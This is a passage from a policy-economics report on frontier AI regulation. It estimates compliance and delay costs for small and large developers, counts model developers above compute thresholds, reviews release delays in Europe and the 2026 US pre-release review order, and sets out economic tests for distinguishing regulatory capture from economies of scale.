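Without a rule, the small developer earns $20 million a month in sales for twelve months and spends $120 million on running costs and $100 million on training, for a gain of $20 million. Losing one month of sales removes that whole gain. The large developer loses ten times as much money but only 10 percent of its gain from the model, and its existing models continue to sell during the wait. The wait costs 13 times as much as the paperwork for the small developer and more than 100 times as much for the large one.

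If the wait also delays the rivals' next models by 30 days, both developers still get twelve months of sales. The small developer then loses only the $10 million it costs to keep operating for another month, so it keeps half its gain, but it has to find that money before it has earned anything. The loss is smaller for a start-up that can use the month to work on its next model, though a start-up may lose everything if its investors lose patience.

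Testing can delay a release even if the law sets no waiting period. The Future Society assumed that an external evaluation of a 10²⁶ FLOP model takes three months and usually has to be done twice, for an average of 5.7 months. It estimated the cost of this testing at about $440,000. But Article 28b would have required developers to comply before release, so if all the testing had to follow training, the small developer in the example would lose $114 million in sales. Developers can reduce the delay by testing earlier versions during training, and The Future Society chose a deliberately pessimistic failure rate. Still, a few weeks of avoidable delay can cost a newcomer more than every item in the official estimates.

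### Safety work that no law required

An estimate of compliance costs should count only measures that a developer would not have taken without the rules. In 2026, leading developers voluntarily delayed or withheld models for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because it fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests.

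Decisions like these can cost far more than the paperwork. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing, or $4.6 billion in six weeks. If its delay left 1 percent of that capacity idle, the cost would be $46 million, 26 times the compliance cost estimated above for a leading model. The actual cost could be lower, since smaller-scale research continues and the chips can do other work.

Counting all safety spending as compliance would also distort comparisons between firms. Suppose an incumbent spends $50 million a year on safety and would spend $45 million without the law, while a newcomer spends $4 million and would otherwise spend $1 million. The law costs the incumbent $5 million and the newcomer $3 million, which is a much heavier burden for the newcomer relative to its size. Comparing total safety budgets would make the incumbent's burden look more than twelve times the newcomer's.

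Companies' statements aren't a reliable baseline either. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic appears in its October prospectus to commit to hosting outside evaluators, but to consider other ways of slowing down worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part. A month later, Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for its rivals. An investor who had relied on the prospectus would have underestimated the company's voluntary safety spending.

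The baseline may also depend on the law. A developer might test more than the law requires because it hopes to avoid stricter rules, in which case regulation is partly responsible for the cost. It might also do so because customers expect it. An entrant would then have to do the testing even without any law, so the cost is part of the natural entry cost.

Researchers also cannot always tell which work is for safety. Casper and colleagues propose that developers exclude activities that serve only to reduce risks to society when calculating whether a model has crossed a legal cost or compute threshold. Counting these activities would discourage testing. But they admit that such activities are hard to separate out, because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful. They would therefore require developers to justify each exclusion in a report that auditors can check.

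Renda and colleagues faced the same problem in 2021. They assumed that sectors that already used a lot of data would be better prepared, and that preparation could save at most half the cost. Their estimates, which did not come from observing what companies did, gave information technology companies the full 50 percent saving and transport companies less than 6 percent.

### Compliance that AI can do

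Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that AI will make many compliance tasks much cheaper. AI agents could run standard evaluations, search a model for weaknesses, draft transparency reports, track changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. Some frontier developers already automate part of their search for weaknesses. O'Keefe generally favours more AI regulation and Frazier less, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease the conflict between safety and innovation.

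O'Keefe and Frazier expect other costs to remain. An AI agent can't physically guard a data centre. Some tests require people, such as those meant to discover how human attackers would try to misuse a model. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period that the law sets in days or months.

Automation should help small developers most because it reduces costs that don't grow with the size of the model. If AI cut The Future Society's cost estimates for documentation and quality management by 90 percent and for internal evaluation by half, but left external evaluation unchanged, the compliance share would drop from 1.36 to 0.52 percent for the 10²⁴ FLOP model and from 0.07 to 0.04 percent for the 10²⁶ FLOP model. The smaller developer would still pay proportionally more, but the gap would shrink from about 1.3 percentage points to half a point. The small developer in the delay example would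 still lose its whole $20 million.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that lawmakers could have a law take effect only once compliance is cheap. In their example, a rule about dangerous models would apply only after an official determines that an automated tool can identify those models for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1 percent. The tool would have to be available to every covered firm on fair terms. Unlike a revenue threshold, such a trigger would limit the cost for all firms and would not penalize them for growing.

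They acknowledge that a model could become capable of serious harm before any tool can check it cheaply, in which case the rule would take effect too late. Officials would also find it hard to predict how much firms would save. Marino and Lane add that a tool that wrongly classifies a system as compliant could expose the developer to penalties and the public to harm, and that checking the information outside suppliers provide about their data is still an open research problem.

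Cheap compliance also requires competition among the vendors of these tools. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that a few vendors could keep prices high, which would leave most of the benefit to firms with more money. They propose that regulators give legal advantages to users of approved tools only when several vendors offer such tools.

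## Observed entry and model releases since AI rules began

Cost estimates predict what developers will spend on compliance but not how many will stay out of the market because of it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's law since January 2026, so researchers can now start to examine what developers have done. The simplest check is to list everyone who has trained a very large model, with the date each first did so.

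### Twelve developers above 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI compiled a list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The version from mid-2025, just before the EU's duties for developers began, contains 33 publicly known models from 12 developers.

| Developer | First model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Year | Largest estimate on the list (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
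| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | 6.4 |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu) | GLM-4 | 2024 | 3.6 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2024 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 15 (speculative) |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 2024 | 1.1 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 1.8 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 5.2 (preliminary) |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 2024 | 46 |
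| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 2025 | 1.1 |

Three developers arrived in 2023, eight in 2024 and one in the first half of 2025. Arrivals had slowed before the EU's duties began, at least among the models Epoch AI could identify.

The count of developers is uncertain because many don't disclose how much computing power they used, so Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware, the amount of training data or the model's benchmark scores. Estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its wider database, Epoch AI considers even "confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, so a model listed at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have used a third of that. Inflection, Aramco and Huawei have no model more than 10 percent above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the true number of developers might be nine rather than twelve. It might also be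 well over twelve, because another 22 models may or may not belong on the list.

A list of entrants also omits companies that left. Inflection released its first model above the threshold in November 2023, and four months later Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. Inflection then stopped competing with the leading laboratories, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act and more than a year before California passed SB 53.

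### Which models pass 10²⁶ FLOP

The American state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and sources disagree about which models exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The only other candidate on the mid-2025 list is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI thinks probably used between 0.5 and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2025 some supporters of SB 53 also counted OpenAI among the developers above the threshold, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 fell below it.

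In December 2026, Anthropic published data on how well its models predict text, in response to an OpenAI proposal to base voluntary limits on that measure (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026) highlights the post's statement that Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. Anthropic later clarified that this includes training after the initial stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, and guesses that the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, used more.

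This is less growth than Anthropic had expected. In early 2025, the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted in Willison (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slowdown partly to heavy investment in more efficient training, and notes that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

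xAI has certainly crossed the American threshold, and Anthropic probably has. OpenAI and Google very likely have too, given their resources, but neither has confirmed it. New York's disclosure filings, which begin in 2027, may make it clearer which developers have crossed it.

These figures also suggest that 10²⁷ FLOP is too high an estimate of the training compute for many leading models of 2026. If 10²⁶ is closer, the 10²⁵ threshold that Sacks opposes is a tenth of what a leading model takes to train, rather than a hundredth. This hardly changes the estimated cost of compliance.

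The effect on who must comply could be much larger. A start-up that can build a competitive model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP has no duties under the three state laws, however capable the model is. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company with excellent researchers can do this. It may be harder for a newcomer, because the leading companies learned to train efficiently by running many expensive experiments.

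### Newcomers that the thresholds miss

Some of the most successful recent entrants don't appear on Epoch AI's list. DeepSeek and Alibaba are probably the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, but Epoch AI estimates the training compute of DeepSeek-V2 at 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, is an even clearer case. Epoch AI's *Kimi K2 (Jul 2025)* ranks its open-weight model Kimi K2 tenth of the 126 models Epoch AI was tracking at its release. Moonshot reported that the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The usual formula for training compute, six times the product of these two numbers, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold for heavier duties. By late 2026 Kimi K2 had fallen to 123rd of 247. Moonshot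 needed relatively little compute to enter, but it has to keep releasing better models to stay near the frontier.

A Stanford analysis covered by The Decoder lists more than a dozen Chinese organisations that openly publish high-performance models, including the start-ups MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Since early 2025, most adapted models published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have been based on Chinese ones. Entry continued in 2026, when the phone maker Xiaomi released a model with a trillion parameters.

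New American laboratories are harder to count because several have raised money but have no frontier model. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, all founded in 2024 or 2025, each raised about $2 billion in 2025, but none had released a frontier model of its own by the end of the year. Reflection AI announced its funding in October, less than two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53. The law evidently didn't deter its investors, though it may have deterred others. Microsoft, which had relied mainly on OpenAI's models, released its first large model trained entirely in-house in August 2025.

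A relative threshold gives a much shorter list. By mid-2025, only xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used to train Grok 4. All five had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024. They are also the five leading developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks. Depending on the definition, the frontier either has about five developers and has gained none since the rules began, or has well over a dozen and is still growing.

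### Before and after the rules

A clean comparison of entry before and after August 2025 would need a complete list for both periods, but Epoch AI's detailed list stops where the second period starts. The best substitute is Epoch AI's record of which model led its capabilities index at each date. No newcomer has taken the lead since the rules began. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, eight models took the lead: six from OpenAI, one from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic set another record in November with Claude Fable 5.2.

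This would be weak evidence of deterrence even if a newcomer had led every year before. Few firms have held the record, and the mid-2025 slowdown shows that entry can drop without a new duty taking effect. Companies may have anticipated the AI Act, but more developers crossed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, the year the EU adopted it, than in any other year on the list.

The supply of chips changed over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A start-up might drop out in the same month that a law takes effect because chips have become harder to rent, rather than because of the law.

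Chance also has a large effect on counts this small. Twelve developers passed 10²⁵ FLOP in the 28 months from March 2023 to June 2025. At that rate, about seven more would have followed in the 16 months after August 2025. A rule that deterred one in five would reduce that number to between five and six, but random variation alone would often change it by two or three.

Epoch AI's May 2025 projection extrapolated past trends to about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80 between its cautious and aggressive scenarios. The actual number may well be lower, since most of Anthropic's models stayed below that level. But Anthropic gave no sign that it was avoiding a legal threshold, and better training methods are enough to explain the lower compute. Using the projection as a counterfactual and attributing the whole shortfall to regulation would therefore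 count technical progress as an effect of the law.

### Late releases in Europe

Model releases far outnumber new developers, which makes them easier to study. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each model's release date in the United States with its dates in the EU and Britain, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

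The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the models in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, or 68 cases in total, counting the EU and Britain separately.

| Most likely main cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 56 | 82% |
| Other causes, such as too little computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product | 9 | 13% |
| Not attributed to either | 3 | 4% |

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text models. Meta was affected most, with about 26 percent of its models released late or not at all in the EU and about 15 percent in Britain.

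Few of the delays kept Europeans from the top-ranked model. British users always got it at the same time as Americans. The exception in the EU was Claude 3 Opus in 2024, whose web version arrived 71 days late while the model led the rankings. European software developers could still build on it from the first day.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. Britain is a useful comparison because its data protection law resembles the EU's but the AI Act doesn't apply there. GovAI attributes the gap between 11 and 7 percent to the EU's more aggressive enforcement of data protection law and its slower guidance on how that law applies to language models. If the Act's duties had deterred releases from August 2025 onward, the gap should have widened. Instead, in the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either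 market.

That result is weak evidence about the effects of enforcement, which the Commission could not begin until August 2026. AI companies might have waited until then to react, as many websites did with the GDPR. Figueiredo (2026) reported the findings in late June in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, and no comparable count yet covers the months since enforcement began.

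The attributions rest partly on companies' public statements, and a company in a dispute with regulators has a reason to blame them for a late product. Euronews (2026) notes that technology companies also cite the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. That law isn't a safety rule either, so a delay caused by regulation may not be a safety compliance cost.

GovAI studied four incumbents, so its data can't show whether any firm decided not to enter. A late release by an incumbent may help entrants. If Meta withholds a model from the EU, customers there may instead try one from Mistral, the French developer. GovAI also counted releases, not how many people or businesses used AI, so its data can't show whether data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption", as Euronews puts it.

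### American control over releases in 2026

In GovAI's view, American national security policy may have been the greater obstacle to European access by 2026. In April, Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, this led the White House to consider, for the first time under the Trump administration, reviewing the most capable models before release.

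An early version of the resulting executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. On 2 June, President Trump signed a revised version that cut the period to 30 days.

The order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days. They then release the model to a limited group of "trusted partners" that they and the government choose together, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for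 Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The wait before a public release can therefore exceed 30 days. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both from all users, presumably because it could not check their citizenship. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days.

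Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. It called the order a de facto preapproval system. In August, the Center for American Progress similarly described the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The two organisations usually disagree about regulation, which makes their agreement here more persuasive.

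The framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A founder can estimate the cost of California's law from its text, but under this framework would have to guess whether a model will be covered, how long its release will take and who will be allowed to use it in the meantime.

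Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking. In that process, an agency publishes a draft and has to consider comments, so a small developer could at least object. Private negotiation with officials favours companies that already have people in Washington.

### Who bore the cost

The visible costs fell on incumbents. The government let Anthropic restore its models on 1 July, after 19 days. Nineteen days is about 5 percent of a model's commercial life if it sells for twelve months before a better one replaces it. OpenAI also lost sales while it could offer GPT-5.6 only to selected customers.

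Newcomers don't seem to have gained much. Fable 5 scored 162.48 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.71, so a customer who lost access to Fable would most likely have switched to OpenAI, another incumbent. Developers of Chinese open-weight models may also have gained some customers, since the American government cannot recall weights that people outside the country have already downloaded.

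Small companies that build applications were probably at a disadvantage too. OpenAI gave a small set of companies early access to GPT-5.6, so they could start building products on it while start-ups without access had to use an older model. If the government continues to help choose who gets early access, this disadvantage will recur with every release.

The burden of review fell on the incumbents because they had the most capable models. A start-up whose model is a year behind has nothing to submit, so a review limited to the best models might even help it catch up. The start-up would face the burden later, when it is about to overtake the leaders and has no older models to bring in revenue while it waits.

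Experience with officials could also give established developers an advantage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that evaluates models, has agreements to test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All five are well funded, and each can learn from repeated reviews what the government will accept. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout warns that the classified tests could lead to a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents. This is plausible, because published guidelines for medical devices shortened the wait for newer firms. But no new laboratory is known to have gone through the American review, so the warning remains a prediction.

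### Registration before launch in China

Since August 2023, China has generally required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Officials check, among other things, whether the service produces politically forbidden content, so much of the compliance cost is unrelated to the dangers that Western safety laws address.

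The requirement has not limited the market to a few incumbents. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. The first companies opened their chatbots to the public under the new rule at the end of August 2023. They included the search company Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, which was less than five months old.

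These are counts of services, not of frontier developers. Many of the registered services are chatbots for a single industry, and a company can register several. The agency also doesn't publish how many applications it refused or how long each one took, so the figures leave out start-ups that gave up while waiting.

Individual cases give only a rough idea of the wait before public release. Baichuan can't have waited more than five months, because the company was no older than that when it released its model to the public. Baidu introduced its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public more than five months later, though the government was still writing the rules for most of that time. Baidu also had other income, which a start-up might not have.

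Chinese developers also have advantages that an American newcomer lacks. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so a start-up there faces less competition at home. The rule covers services offered to the Chinese public, which probably means a developer can publish a model's weights, or sell access abroad, without waiting for registration. Moonshot could therefore reach users elsewhere even if approval at home took months. China's record makes it hard to argue that prior approval alone leaves a market to a few incumbents, but we can't tell from that record how many more developers China would have had without the approval requirement.

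## Tests that separate regulatory capture from economies of scale

Suppose a safety rule costs every developer in a market $5 million a year. A large developer can afford this, but a small one can't and leaves the market. Legislators may have written the rule on the advice of independent engineers, without considering who could afford it. Or the large developer's lobbyists may have drafted it because they expected the small one to leave. The market shares are the same either way, so counting firms can't distinguish economies of scale in compliance from regulatory capture.

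The remedy depends on whether the cause is regulatory capture or economies of scale. If small firms are at a disadvantage only because compliance is cheaper at scale, an exemption or a subsidised audit can help them and keep most of the safety benefit. If the incumbent shaped the rule in its own favour, the rule may have little safety benefit, and the next one may have the same fault unless someone else writes it.

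### Inferring motives from results

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article, now the standard reference for "regulatory capture", never uses the phrase.

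Stigler explained why industries prefer limits on entry to subsidies. A subsidy attracts new firms, which shrink each incumbent's share, while a limit on entry keeps them out. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, when he wrote, had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also tested the idea on truck weight limits, which every state had by the early 1930s. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, for which trucks couldn't yet compete, and where the roads were good. The data fit these predictions, and the three factors together explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But good roads can bear heavier trucks, so a legislature that cared only about road damage would have produced part of the same pattern.

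Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. This difference is harder to explain as a way to protect roads, because the number of stations on a truck's route doesn't affect how much it damages the road.

In a later note, Stigler made this approach a general rule, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By that rule, the large developer in the opening example captured the regulation in both versions of the story. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

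Sam Peltzman, who measured the effect of the 1962 drug amendments, later offered a less absolute version of Stigler's view. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. A finding that a safety law hurt small developers would therefore not show whether the law was worth having or who was behind it.

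### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- state what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong
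- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

Evidence that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or benefited from regulation, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator. Olney predicted that the regulator would come to share the railways' views. The letter records only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways captured the agency.

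Critics of AI rules cite a similar remark by Mark Zuckerberg, who said in 2018 that a large company like Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one might find it harder (Reason, June 2026). The remark is good evidence that incumbents understand economies of scale in compliance, but not that they designed any particular rule to exploit them.

Few cases meet the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they find it hard to prove the airlines' intent and action. They admit their standard may miss some real capture, but consider false accusations the more common error. Carpenter and Moss also think capture is usually a matter of degree, and they criticise Djankov and colleagues' study of business registration for treating regulation as either good or captured. Under weak capture, an industry reduces a rule's benefits,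 but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one.

Capture can also weaken regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it accounts for most of the recent concern about regulators. An industry may find it easier to unite behind lower costs for everyone than behind a barrier that helps only some of its members. Carpenter and Moss add that the old account, in which incumbents use regulation to keep out competitors, fits modern health and safety rules less well because fewer regulators now deal with a single industry. The frontier AI laws, however, cover one industry with a handful of large firms, which is much closer to the conditions Stigler had in mind.

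The hardest part of testing for capture is usually saying what the public interest requires. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could take it from the statutes that elected legislators passed, and look for policy that serves the industry instead of the statute's purpose. That would work for detecting capture of a regulator that fails to enforce SB 53. It can't detect capture of the legislature, because a law that lobbyists wrote would count as the public interest.

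### Favouring early firms without being captured

A regulator can favour established firms even if no firm influences it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows this with a model of drug approval. The regulator receives test results over time and decides when to approve a drug. Approving a dangerous drug damages its reputation, and the decision is hard to reverse, so it benefits from waiting for more results, especially when it knows least about the drug.

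Part of a drug's danger depends on the company that makes it, and the regulator learns about the company from its earlier drugs. If the regulator's uncertainty about a newcomer (the variance of its estimate) is 1, then its uncertainty about a company with M approved drugs and no others under review is

1 / (1 + M)

After nine approvals it is a tenth of what it was. The regulator therefore approves the familiar company's drugs sooner on average than a newcomer's, even if they are no safer. Up to a point, this holds even if the familiar company has a worse safety record than average.

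Companies that reach a new market early have another advantage, because patients press hardest for a drug when they have no treatment. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease, and the first drug would cure 40 percent of them. A second drug that cures 40 percent of the remaining 60,000 would help 24,000. Even a better drug that cured 60 percent of that group would help only 36,000, compared with 40,000 for the first drug, so the regulator would face less pressure to approve it quickly.

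*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker 2010) examined 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006. Later entrants to the market for a disease waited longer for approval, by 3.6 months for each standard deviation in the logarithm of their order of entry. An agency that protected the first companies would produce the same delays as one that served patients. However, the size of the delay depended heavily on characteristics of the disease and not on those of the company, which supports the patient-based explanation over capture. The sample includes only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it leaves out companies that gave up while they waited.

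The familiarity argument applies easily to AI because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testing agreements with five developers, so it will know more about them than about a newcomer. Faster clearance for their models would not by itself show capture. But the formula predicts that a newcomer should catch up quickly, since its first approval halves the regulator's uncertainty about it. A disadvantage that persisted after several successful reviews would be harder to explain by unfamiliarity.

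### What share prices can reveal

Investors have a reason to work out who gains from a rule, and they trade on their conclusions within hours. Economists can therefore use an event study, which compares a company's return on the day of regulatory news with the return expected from the market's movement. If the market rises by 1 percent and a company that normally moves with it rises by 3 percent, the remaining 2 percent is the abnormal return. For a company worth $10 billion, that means investors value the news at about $200 million.

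Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, applied this method to two rules. The first was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) limit on cotton dust in textile mills. The second was a ban on significantly worsening the air in clean areas, which a 1973 Supreme Court decision left in place. The ban made it harder to build new metal smelters in those areas, while existing smelters could keep operating. In both cases, they found that the regulated companies' share prices rose, as expected if the rules protected incumbents from competition.

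Four years later, *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) reported the opposite result, that the cotton dust standard had reduced the value of the companies it covered. Studies can disagree in this way because investors rarely learn about a regulation all on one day. OSHA proposed its standard in 1976 and issued it in 1978, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. An event study can give different answers depending on which of these events, or the many smaller ones between them, the researchers treat as a surprise to investors.

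The smelter result is the more convincing of the two, because the ban was stricter on new plants than old ones and investors had an obvious reason to expect a benefit. The cotton dust standard is a poor example of capture, although economists have used it as one. W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that the large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive because of inertia, public support and the many ways to block new legislation in Congress. The firms may also have lost money on the standard at first and come to prefer it later, because once they had paid for the equipment, they had little to gain from letting a competitor do without it.

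Even a clear rise in a company's share price shows only that the company gained from a rule, not that it sought the rule, since companies sometimes profit from rules they fought. The share prices of smaller rivals can help show how the rule works. A safety rule may make customers trust the whole industry more, an effect that *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) considers for approval rules. In that case, large and small firms may both gain. If the rule works as a barrier instead, small firms should lose value while large ones gain.

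This test is hard to apply to frontier AI because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the debates over the California and New York laws. Investors set a private company's value in funding rounds months apart, and much besides one law changes in between. Google and Meta have daily share prices, but frontier models are only part of their business. A rule worth $100 million to a company worth $3 trillion would move its share price by about 0.003 percent, far too little to detect among ordinary daily changes. Anthropic's planned share sale would help test future rules but comes too late for the existing ones.

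### What each explanation predicts

Since no single measure settles the question, it makes sense to check several against each other.

| Evidence | If compliance costs are negligible | If compliance is cheaper at scale | If incumbents captured the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying positions | Firms of every size spend little on the issue | Small firms object most; large firms object less | Incumbents push for terms that burden rivals, or get terms that burden themselves removed |
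| Small-firm exemptions | Exemptions make little difference | Small firms ask for them, and legislators have good reason to agree | Incumbents try to narrow them, unless they need small firms' political support |
| Duties with no safety purpose | Rare | Rare | Present, and heavier for rivals |
| Incumbents' profits | No change | A small fall, or a rise if rivals leave | A rise, or a cost avoided |
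| Control of standards | Few firms bother to take part | Large firms send more experts, but others can still win the argument | Incumbents control the votes, the money or access to the tests |

Profits are the weakest of these tests because they can rise under either of the last two explanations. They also depend on much besides safety law. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that competition regulators in America and Europe worry mainly about chips, cloud computing and a few platforms' control of distribution.

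An exemption for small developers is consistent with regulatory capture, particularly if it covers firms that were never going to compete with the incumbents. Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so an industry that wants protection often has to share the benefits with them. When the government handed out quotas to import cheap foreign oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent, yet Stigler considered the quotas a clear case of regulation for the industry's benefit.

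Duties with no safety purpose are the clearest sign of regulatory capture, because economies of scale don't explain why anyone would write them. The three state AI laws have no obvious equivalent of the railway-station rule in Texas. The duty least related to safety is probably New York's requirement that large developers, and only they, pay a share of the regulator's costs.

### How AI companies have lobbied

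Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control over information that governments need. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. Critics of compliance costs usually raise a different concern, that regulation will deter entry. The interviews record opinions about what could happen and don't establish that it has.

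The companies have often lobbied for weaker rules. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. But a month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act.

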